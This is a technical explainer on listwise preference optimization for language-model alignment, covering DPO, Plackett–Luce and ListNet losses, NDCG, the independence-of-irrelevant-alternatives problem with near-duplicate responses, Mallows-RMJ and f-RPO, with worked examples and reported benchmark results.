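# Listwise preference optimization: aligning language models with ranked lists of responses

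## What does it mean to treat alignment as ranking a list of responses?

Listwise preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on several responses to the same prompt at once, using a ranking of those responses or a grade for each. They are used late in training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge corpus, then usually learns to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that its developers adjust it using judgments about which of its answers are better. Such judgments are popular because people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an excellent one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

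Most preference datasets contain two responses to each prompt x and record which one the judge preferred. A listwise dataset contains K ≥ 3 responses per prompt and some record of how they compare. One reason to collect lists is efficiency. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *LiPO* that ranking several responses spreads the work of reading the prompt across them, and that sampling many responses from one shared prompt takes little compute.

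### The loss for a pair

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, takes two steps. Developers train a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips both steps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and steadier training, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) still lists RLHF and DPO as the standard methods.

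The derivation is worth following, because the listwise losses reuse it. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their rewards r:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance.

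Next comes the goal of RLHF. The developer wants a policy π_θ (the language model in training) that earns high reward without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the policy's own starting point. So the policy should maximise its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from the reference's. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

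$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference's probabilities and scales up the responses with high reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the result add up to one, and it is the awkward part, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

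Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the unknown term cancels. That leaves, for each response, a score that needs only the probabilities of two models:

$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

This score s is DPO's implicit reward. Writing s_w for the score of the preferred response and s_l for the score of the other, the DPO loss is

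$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big]$$

When training starts, the policy is a copy of the reference, so every score is 0. With β = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used, a score of 0.5 means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce the response as the reference is. A response of a hundred tokens (the word-pieces in which language models write) reaches this score if each token becomes only about 10% more likely.

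Each pair pushes the preferred response's probability up and the other's down, with a weight proportional to σ(s_l − s_w), the probability that the current scores assign to the wrong order. This weight is large when the model has the pair badly backwards and close to zero when it already orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this factor, the language model could degenerate.

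Z(x) cancels in comparisons among any number of responses to the same prompt, so the same scores can be used for a list of three or eight responses as well as for a pair. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO for full rankings, based on the Plackett–Luce model, but reported no experiments with it.

### Prompts as queries, responses as documents

People who build search engines had been training on ranked lists for years before this. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Tie-Yan Liu, 2009) describes their field, learning to rank, in roughly these terms. The training set contains queries, a group of documents for each query, and relevance judgments. These judgments may be grades for single documents ("Perfect" down to "Bad"), preferences between two documents, or an order over the whole group. A model learns to score each document, and when a new query arrives, the system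 sorts the documents by score.

*LiPO* applies this set-up to alignment. The prompt becomes the query, the candidate responses become the documents, and a label ψ between 0 and 1 replaces the relevance judgment. The policy is the ranking model, and its scores s are used to sort the responses. A training method is then defined by its loss function, which maps the K labels and K scores to a number.

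Some recent alignment methods repeat old ranking methods. RankNet, from 2005, penalises each pair of web pages in which page i should rank above page j by log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), up to a scale parameter (Burges, 2010, *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*). This is the DPO loss in different notation, because −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)). The only difference is that RankNet computes the scores from features of the page, while DPO computes them from a ratio of probabilities.

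The analogy with search engines is imperfect. A search engine shows its user the list, while a chatbot's user normally sees only one response, drawn from the policy. Ranking the candidates well matters here only because the scores are computed from the policy's probabilities, so raising a good answer's score makes the policy produce it more often. But the score is relative to the reference, so a response that the reference almost never gives can have the highest score on its list and still almost never appear. Also, unlike the relevance scores of web pages, a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so making one response more likely makes others less likely, including responses that aren't on the list.

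### Where the lists come from

Rankings can come from human annotators, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The public OpenAssistant dataset also includes a human rank for each response, and Liu and colleagues used about 2,600 of its English prompts with exactly three ranked responses for training. To turn ranks into labels, they compared each response with every response in the list, including itself, and averaged the results, counting a win as 1, a loss as 0 and the comparison with itself as 0.5. Three ranked responses therefore always get labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, no matter how much better the annotator thought one was than the next.

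A reward model can supply finer labels without a human judging every new list. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare every pair, and took each response's average probability of winning as its label. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the list length, and the same response gets a higher label among weak responses than among strong ones. The reward model also makes mistakes. On held-out human preference data, it picked the response people preferred 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

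For code and mathematics, a program can label the responses. The label may be the share of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) that a solution passes, or 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Right-or-wrong labels produce many ties. If three out of eight answers are correct, 15 of the 28 pairs have a winner and the other 13 are tied.

### Four candidates, three kinds of loss

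To see how the losses work, suppose a judge has graded four responses to one prompt and the policy is partway through training.

| Candidate | Label ψ | Current score s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The responses are in the order A, B, C, D by label and B, A, C, D by score, so the model wrongly puts B above A but orders the other five pairs correctly.

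Tie-Yan Liu sorts ranking methods by how much of the list the loss function takes in. A pointwise loss takes one candidate at a time and compares its score with its label, for instance by the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\psi_k - s_k)^2$$

Here the loss is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.91. B is in the wrong place but adds only 0.01, because its score of 0.5 is close to its label of 0.6. The loss also penalises changes that do not affect the ranking. If every score matched its label and all four then rose by 1, the order and the gaps would stay the same, yet the loss would go from 0 to 4. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so the loss constrains a quantity that the preferences do not determine.

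A pairwise loss looks at two candidates at a time and depends only on the difference of their scores. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* gives the general form, a sum of some function of that difference over all pairs with a known winner. With the logistic function from DPO and RankNet, and equal weight for every pair, it becomes the all-pairs loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

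| Pair, better candidate first | Score difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| A, C | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| B, C | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| B, D | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| C, D | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The total loss is about 3.33, down from 4.16 at the start of training, when all scores were 0. The one misordered pair accounts for a quarter of the current loss. The correctly ordered pairs still add to the loss, because the logistic loss is positive at any margin and shrinks as the margin widens.

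The net push on each candidate's score is the sum of σ(s_l − s_w) over its pairs, with a plus sign when the candidate is the winner and a minus sign when it is the loser. This gives +1.40 for A, +0.11 for B, −0.40 for C and −1.11 for D. Surprisingly, the loss still pushes B up a little even though its score is already too high, because its two wins slightly outweigh its defeat by A. The order becomes correct only because A's score rises much faster.

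A listwise loss takes in the whole group at once. One example is the softmax loss from ListNet, a ranking method of 2007:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j \psi_j} \,\log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The softmax loss turns the labels into shares that add up to one, does the same with the exponentials of the scores, and penalises the mismatch. (*LiPO* prints the formula without its leading minus sign.) The labels give target shares of 0.43, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.05 for A to D, and the scores give 0.26, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.16. The loss is 1.31, against a minimum of 1.21 for a perfect match. B's share is larger than its target, so the softmax loss pushes B down, whereas the all-pairs loss pushed it up for the same labels and scores. Other listwise losses, such as the Plackett–Luce loss, start from the probability of the complete ranking.

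### Scoring the order itself: DCG and NDCG

A loss is there to drive training. To judge how good a ranking is, search researchers mostly use separate measures, and the most important one here is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, based it on two observations about people reading search results: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and a document is worth less the further down it stands, because the reader may never get there. They used the raw relevance grade as the gain. The version now in common use has an exponential gain:

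$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_i} - 1}{\log_2(1 + \tau(i))}$$

where τ(i) is the position of candidate i when the model's scores decide the order. NDCG is DCG divided by the highest value that any order of the same candidates could reach, so a perfect order gets 1.

In the example, the gains are 0.866 for A, 0.516 for B, 0.414 for C and 0.072 for D. Positions one to four have weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. The correct order has a DCG of 1.429. The model's order, which puts B first, has a DCG of 1.300, so its NDCG is 1.300 / 1.429, or about 0.91.

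That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Reversing the list would still give 0.67, so on these four labels NDCG can only range from 0.67 to 1. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that NDCG with a logarithmic discount tends to 1 as the number of items grows, whatever the ranking function. It also shows that NDCG can still consistently distinguish substantially different ranking functions, so comparing two models' scores is more informative than looking at how close either score is to 1.

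Unlike a count of misordered pairs, DCG takes position into account. Had the model swapped C and D instead of A and B, it would also have made exactly one mistake, and its NDCG would have been 0.98. The two measures can even disagree about which list is better. Burges shows a list of web pages with 13 misordered pairs, then moves the top page down three places and the lowest relevant page up five, which reduces the count to 11. These counts are consistent with two relevant pages moving from positions 1 and 15 to positions 4 and 10, in which case DCG drops from 1.25 to 0.72.

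It is less clear that position should matter in the same way for alignment, since no one reads the policy's list of candidates from the top and may stop early. The exponential gain also changes the labels much less here than in search. On the usual relevance grades from 0 to 4, it gives a page with the top grade fifteen times the gain of a page with grade 1, but on labels between 0 and 1 it differs from the label by at most 0.09.

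DCG is also hard to optimize by gradient descent because it changes only when two candidates swap places. As B's score falls from 0.5 toward 0.2, NDCG stays at 0.91, then jumps to 1 when B drops below A. The gradient is zero wherever NDCG is flat, so the losses above use the scores directly. LambdaRank, which inspired *LiPO*'s own loss, keeps the pairwise loss and weights each pair by how much swapping the two candidates would change the measure.

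### What the order leaves out

The all-pairs loss uses the labels only to decide which response in each pair is better. Liu and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two lists of three responses, one labeled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and the other (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first list has an excellent answer, a middling one and a useless one, while the answers in the second are nearly interchangeable. Both lists have the same order, so given the same scores, the all-pairs loss is the same for both, as is any other loss that depends only on the order. The policy is therefore trained as strongly to separate the responses labeled 0.51 and 0.49 as those labeled 0.99 and 0.01.

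NDCG reflects the difference between the wide and narrow lists. Ranking the wide list exactly backwards lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.61, while ranking the narrow list backwards lowers it to about 0.99. The softmax loss also reflects the difference, because its target shares are 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 for the wide list and almost equal thirds for the narrow one.

This doesn't settle whether a loss should use the sizes of the labels. Tie-Yan Liu criticises ranking methods that fit relevance grades by regression, arguing that a grade is a qualitative judgment rather than a real quantity to predict. The same objection applies to labels made from human ranks, since the even steps between 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 come from the averaging formula, not the annotator. With a reward model, the gaps at least reflect the model's confidence, so they are about as useful as that confidence is reliable. A loss that uses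 only the order discards this information, but badly calibrated scores affect it only if they put the responses in the wrong order.

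## How does the Plackett–Luce model extend DPO from pairs to rankings?

The Plackett–Luce (PL) model gives a probability to every possible ranking of K candidates. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a judge picks the best candidate, removes it, and repeats with the rest until only one is left. At each stage, the judge picks each remaining candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) notes that R. Duncan Luce (1959) and Robin Plackett (1975) arrived at the model independently.

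Number the responses in the judge's order, from y₁ (best) to y_K (worst), and write r_k for the reward of y_k. The probability of the ranking is then a product with one factor per stage:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The last factor is always 1, because only one candidate remains.

The same formula also follows from a model of how judges choose. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a population of judges who share a base reward for each response, to which each judge's own taste adds a random amount. If these amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), and each judge picks the response with the highest total, the choice probabilities exactly match those of a PL stage. If each judge instead ranks the whole list by these totals, the rankings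 follow the PL model, as *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) explains. The independence assumption causes problems when two responses on the list are nearly identical.

### Replacing rewards with scores

PL-DPO turns this probability into a loss for the policy. The derivation begins with the best policy for RLHF, π\* = π_ref e^{r/β} / Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove this formula by rewriting the objective. Maximising expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is the same as minimising

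$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*.

Solving for the reward gives r = s + β log Z(x), where s is the score of the best policy. Putting this into one stage of the PL model gives

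$$\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{r_j}} = \frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{s_k}}{Z(x)^{\beta} \sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_j}}$$

All the candidates answer the same prompt, so they share the factor Z(x)^β, and it cancels at every stage no matter how many candidates remain. The PL-DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the product, averaged over the dataset. For one list it is

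$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big( \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j} - s_k \Big)$$

With K = 2, only the first choice has more than one option. Its probability is e^{s₁} / (e^{s₁} + e^{s₂}), which equals σ(s₁ − s₂), so the loss is the DPO loss.

Rafailov and colleagues sketched this derivation in an appendix to the original DPO paper. The loss is older and is known in learning to rank as ListMLE (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation); *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) notes that the two are equivalent. Their appendix added the argument for using a policy's log-ratio as the score. This choice loses no generality, because if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function for the PL model matches the scores of exactly one policy up to a constant per prompt. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy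 RLHF* (2025) repeats the derivation for SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, and the constant still cancels.

The PL model's choice probabilities differ from the policy's output probabilities, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose B's reward exceeds C's by 0.5. A judge then picks B over C 62% of the time. But with β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of B against C by e^{10}, or about 22,000. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) takes the policy aligned with the PL model to be one that samples each response in proportion to e^r, which would produce B and C in a ratio of 62 to 38. PL-DPO has the same target as RLHF, which is the far more lopsided policy.

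### The loss and its gradient on four candidates

In the running example, the judge's order is A, B, C, D and the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.3. The exponentials of the scores are 1.22, 1.65, 1.00 and 0.74, which add up to 4.61. So the first stage gives A a probability of 1.22 / 4.61, or 0.265, and a loss of −log 0.265 = 1.33.

To see how training changes the scores, write p_k(i) for the probability of candidate i at stage k. Gradient descent pushes the score of the candidate in rank i by

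$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}}{\partial s_i} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{i} p_k(i)$$

At each stage, the gradient raises the chosen candidate's score in proportion to one minus its probability. It lowers the score of each candidate it beat in proportion to that candidate's own probability, and leaves the scores of those already removed unchanged.

| Stage | Probability | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
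| A from A, B, C, D | 0.26 | 1.33 | +0.74 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| B from B, C, D | 0.49 | 0.72 | | +0.51 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| C from C, D | 0.57 | 0.55 | | | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| Whole ranking | 0.074 | 2.60 | +0.74 | +0.16 | −0.09 | −0.80 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) At the start of training, when every score is 0, all 24 orders are equally likely and the loss is log 24 = 3.18. Training has since raised the probability of the judge's order from 4.2% to 7.4%, but the most likely order under the policy is B, A, C, D, at 8.5%.

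The policy wrongly ranks B first. The first stage pushes B down by 0.36, but the second pushes it up by 0.51 because B should beat C and D. Overall, B rises slightly, as it did under the all-pairs loss.

Each push contributes to the gradient for the language model's parameters after being multiplied by β and by the gradient of the response's log-probability. In Tang and Feng's version of the formula, each stage resembles a DPO update with several losers. The size of the update is the total probability that the current scores give to the wrong choices (0.74 at the first stage). The losers share the downward push in proportion to e^s, so the highest-scoring wrong candidate gets the largest share. With two candidates, the only loser gets the whole push, which gives the DPO gradient.

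PL-DPO initially lowers the worst response more than it raises the best one, whereas the all-pairs loss pushes both equally hard. With every score at 0, the all-pairs loss pushes the four candidates by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, while PL-DPO pushes them by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. In PL-DPO, the push on the best candidate can never exceed 1 because that candidate is removed after the first stage. The worst candidate is pushed down at every stage, so the imbalance grows with the list. In a list of eight, the initial pushes on the first and last candidates are +0.88 and −1.72.

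### Single-best, top-k and target distributions

Judges do not always rank a whole list. If they only name their favourite, the first stage is all there is to train on. The single-best loss for a winner w is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j} - s_w$$

*STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, uses this likelihood to compare one good response with several bad ones. Economists call the underlying choice model the multinomial logit. Tang and Feng also derive a version for top-k feedback, where the judge ranks the best k candidates and leaves the rest unordered. This version keeps only the first k stages of the PL loss. Because only one candidate remains at the last stage, ranking the top K − 1 candidates is the same as ranking all K.

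A judge may also name several good responses without ordering them, as users do when they click on several recommended items. The PL probability is then the sum of the probabilities of the possible orders. For A and B as the top two in either order, it is 0.13 + 0.15 = 0.28. The number of orders grows quickly, reaching 120 for five clicked items. *Mult-DPO* (2026), written for recommender systems, derives a multinomial likelihood as a simpler substitute for the sum.

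ListNet's softmax loss goes the other way and asks for more than an order. It is the cross-entropy between the candidates' target shares and the shares that their scores give them. If the target puts everything on one candidate, this becomes the single-best loss. In general, the push on each score is its target share minus its current share. The losses treat the four candidates quite differently:

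| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +1.40 | +0.11 | −0.40 | −1.11 |
| PL-DPO, full ranking | +0.74 | +0.16 | −0.09 | −0.80 |
| PL-DPO, top 2 | +0.74 | +0.16 | −0.51 | −0.38 |
| PL-DPO, single best | +0.74 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Softmax with graded targets | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.11 |

Top-2 feedback pushes C down more than D, even though the judge graded C at 0.5 and D at 0.1. The loss no longer compares C with D, so it pushes down harder on whichever has the higher model score.

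The PL loss for a fixed ranking keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so no finite scores minimize it. The softmax loss with graded targets does reach its minimum at finite scores, when the policy matches the targets and the score of A exceeds the score of D by log 9, or about 2.2. If the gap grows beyond that, further training shrinks it. This is useful if the grades are meaningful and harmful otherwise.

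*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) builds on this loss to combine several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method is called λ-DPO, where λ is a set of non-negative weights on the objectives that add up to one. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, weighting the losses for different objectives is equivalent to training toward a weighted average of their targets. Suppose the shares of 0.43, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.05 describe helpfulness, and a second objective has targets of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined targets are 0.35, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.14. This λ is unrelated to LambdaRank and to the lambda weights in *LiPO*, which depend on the effect of swapping two candidates.

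### What happens when two responses are nearly the same?

The PL model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in Luce's sense, which means that the ratio between two candidates' chances of being picked does not depend on what else is on the list. In the example, A's chance is 0.74 times B's whether or not C and D are on the list.

Xu and colleagues show why this fails for text. Suppose a model must guess someone's favourite pet, and people split evenly between "dog" and "cat". Now add "feline" as a third option. A PL model with equal rewards gives each word a third, so adding a synonym for "cat" reduces the share for "dog" from a half to a third. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline", giving each a quarter of the total.

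Training infers scores from choices instead, and the error can then reverse a preference. In another of their examples, 60% of judges prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. A list contains two versions of the majority's answer and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two versions, so the choice rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To fit these rates, the single-best loss scores the minority's answer log(4/3), or 0.29, higher than the others. If the list had only one version of each answer, the same judges' choices would lead the loss to score the majority's answer 0.41 higher.

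Xu and colleagues prove a general result for judges who only name their favourite. Let ζ be the share of sampled candidates that are of the majority's kind. If the share of judges in the majority is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}$$

then, given enough data, DPO produces a policy that gives only the minority's kind of answer. The proof treats answers of the same kind as interchangeable. For K = 2 the threshold is always one half, which a majority exceeds by definition, so pairs are safe. For K = 3 it is (1 + ζ)/3, and as K grows it approaches ζ. With long lists, then, the better kind of answer loses whenever its share of the candidates exceeds its share of the judges. This is an awkward property, since a good reference policy will mostly produce good candidates.

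Full rankings work better, at least in the three-response case. Suppose every judge also ranks the remaining two responses, and puts the two versions of the majority's answer in random order. At the second stage, judges in the majority pick the remaining version of their answer over the minority's, a win that single-best feedback doesn't record. Maximising the PL likelihood then puts each version of the majority's answer ahead of the minority's by log 2, or 0.69. This order is right, but the gap implies that 67% of judges prefer the majority's answer, rather than 60%. The bias now favours the duplicated answer, which comes out ahead once more than 44% of judges prefer it, whereas with single-best feedback it needs more than 67%.

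Xu and colleagues also tested single-best feedback on real text. They trained a small reward model on short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller answers from GPT-4 to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4 also judged the answers, with instructions to favour informative ones 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs when each list had one answer from each model, but in less than 50% when each list had three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. The judge still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each was chosen only about 23% of the time, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and a deliberately unbalanced list, so it shows that a trained network can fail this way, but not how often. Developers who sample all their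 candidates from one model are still likely to get some near-duplicates.

IIA also has a second meaning in voting theory, where it requires that adding an option not change the group's choice between two others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests this version on synthetic preferences. With two options, the RLHF-trained policy almost always chose the one the majority preferred. After the researchers added a third option, the policy gave almost all its probability to the other original option. So a method can assume IIA in Luce's sense and violate it in the voting sense. The paper's proposed alternative, a voting rule called the maximal lottery, kept the majority's choice in both cases.

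### Other models of choice

The PL model is one of many models of how people choose from a set. Tang and Feng propose ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), which takes any choice model whose probabilities depend only on the rewards and whose likelihood is manageable, and replaces the rewards with DPO's scores. Some of these models, such as the nested logit, allow the random part of one response's reward to correlate with another's, so they suit near-duplicate responses better than the PL model does. Tang and Feng mention the nested logit but test only the PL model and Mallows-RMJ, which belongs to a different family.

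A Mallows model starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they lie from it. The RMJ version measures that distance with the "reverse major index", which leads to a simple formula for the judge's favourite. If d candidates on the list stand above a response in the central ranking, the judge picks that response with probability

$$\frac{\phi^{\,d}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}$$

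where φ, between 0 and 1, says how much judges disagree. With φ = 0.5 and four candidates, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. Only the order matters, so a judge picks the better of two responses two-thirds of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better.

This model does not satisfy IIA, but it still has the problem of duplicates. When the choice rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the most likely central ranking sorts the responses by how often judges chose them, so the minority's answer again comes first.

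The resulting loss counts how many candidates the policy scores above the winner. Because a count has no useful gradient, Tang and Feng smooth it with the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ}} = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{j \ne w} \sigma(s_j - s_w)$$

They estimate φ(x) from the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, so prompts where the model is confident get more weight. For top-k feedback, the loss compares neighbouring responses in the ranking, with larger weights near the top. It also compares the k-th response with all the unranked ones. In the running example with k = 2, the misordered pair A and B accounts for 71% of the loss.

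The smoothed count differs from DPO mainly in how it treats large errors. Suppose the policy scores the loser 4 above the winner. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The smoothed count gives it 0.018, against a maximum of 0.25 for equal scores. This small weight helps when the label is wrong, and Tang and Feng suggest that this robustness may explain their results. But it also means that the loss barely corrects the policy's worst mistakes when the label is right.

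For their experiments, Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with a reward model. The pairwise methods trained on the best and worst of the five. A GPT model then compared the trained models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. These are the win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
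|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| PL, single best | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Mallows-RMJ, single best | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| PL, top 2 | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

Tang and Feng report that Mallows-RMJ with top-2 feedback raises the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 19.5 points, but they measure this gain against IPO, a weaker baseline, because they count DPO as a special case of their framework. The gain over DPO is 12.8 points. Most of it comes from the choice model rather than the longer lists, since training with the Mallows-RMJ loss on the same pairs as DPO gives a gain of 8.5 points.

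This improvement depends on the measure and the judge. On the length-controlled measure, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, the gain over DPO shrinks to 0.7 points. On Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain disappears. DPO and the ranked methods all score between 24.9% and 25.9%, with margins of error of 1.3 points or more, and Mallows-RMJ on pairs has the highest score. Results for other models are also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ with top-2 feedback beat DPO on the raw win rate (59.8% against 56.1%) but lost on the length-controlled one (55.6% against 58.0%). On Mistral-7B, it clearly beat DPO on both.

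Longer rankings did not help much. With five candidates, the raw AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% for k = 1, 53.0% for k = 2, 52.6% for k = 3 and 51.1% for k = 4 (the full ranking). These differences are close to the standard error of 1.7 points. Tang and Feng argue that the order of the lower candidates adds noise because it is harder to judge.

### Ranked feedback without a choice model

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, propose f-RPO, a method that drops the choice model. It uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function f of the ratio between their probabilities. Different functions give the KL divergence, total variation and others. Earlier work treated pairwise alignment as estimating a divergence between preferred and rejected responses, and f-RPO extends this approach to rankings.

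They first build two distributions from each ranked list. To draw a "better" response, pick rank i with probability proportional to K − i. To draw a "worse" one, pick a rank i in the same way and then a lower rank j with probability proportional to j − i. In a list of four, the candidates have these chances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn as better, u | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
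| Drawn as worse, v | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

For total variation and for reverse KL, which performed best, the losses can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}(v_k - u_k)\,\sigma(s_k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RKL}} = \sum_k \big(u_k e^{-s_k} + v_k s_k\big)$$

In both formulas, the ranking sets the weights and each score contributes on its own, so neither contains a difference between two scores. Adding a constant to every score changes these losses but not the PL-DPO loss. For the same reason, when K = 2, f-RPO becomes the earlier pairwise divergence method rather than DPO. The total-variation loss in that method is half of σ(s_l) − σ(s_w).

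Haldar and colleagues prove that at the optimum the scores never reverse the true ranking, but the scores can tie, and under total variation the ties are extensive. If the four scores could move freely, the total-variation loss would push A and B toward plus infinity and C and D toward minus infinity, without separating A from B or C from D. Reverse KL does separate them, with an ideal score of log 4 (1.39) for B and log 0.6 (−0.51) for C. The proof also assumes that a single true quality determines every ranking, so it does not cover judges who disagree, the case in which duplicates caused problems for the PL model.

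To compare the methods, Haldar and colleagues had four models of different strengths write five responses per prompt (one model wrote two) and ranked the responses with a reward model. They kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring responses, which left 1,675 training prompts. They used Spearman's correlation to measure how well each trained model's probabilities, adjusted for length, reproduced the reward model's order on new lists. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order.

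| Method | Correlation, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correlation, Qwen2.5-7B | Best response found, 7B | AlpacaEval win rate over base model, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.04 | 0.44 | 29.3% | |
| PL-DPO | 0.05 | 0.45 | 30.5% | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 0.04 | 0.47 | 29.8% | 58.8% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.13 | 0.49 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.15 | 0.48 | 29.8% | 70.1% |

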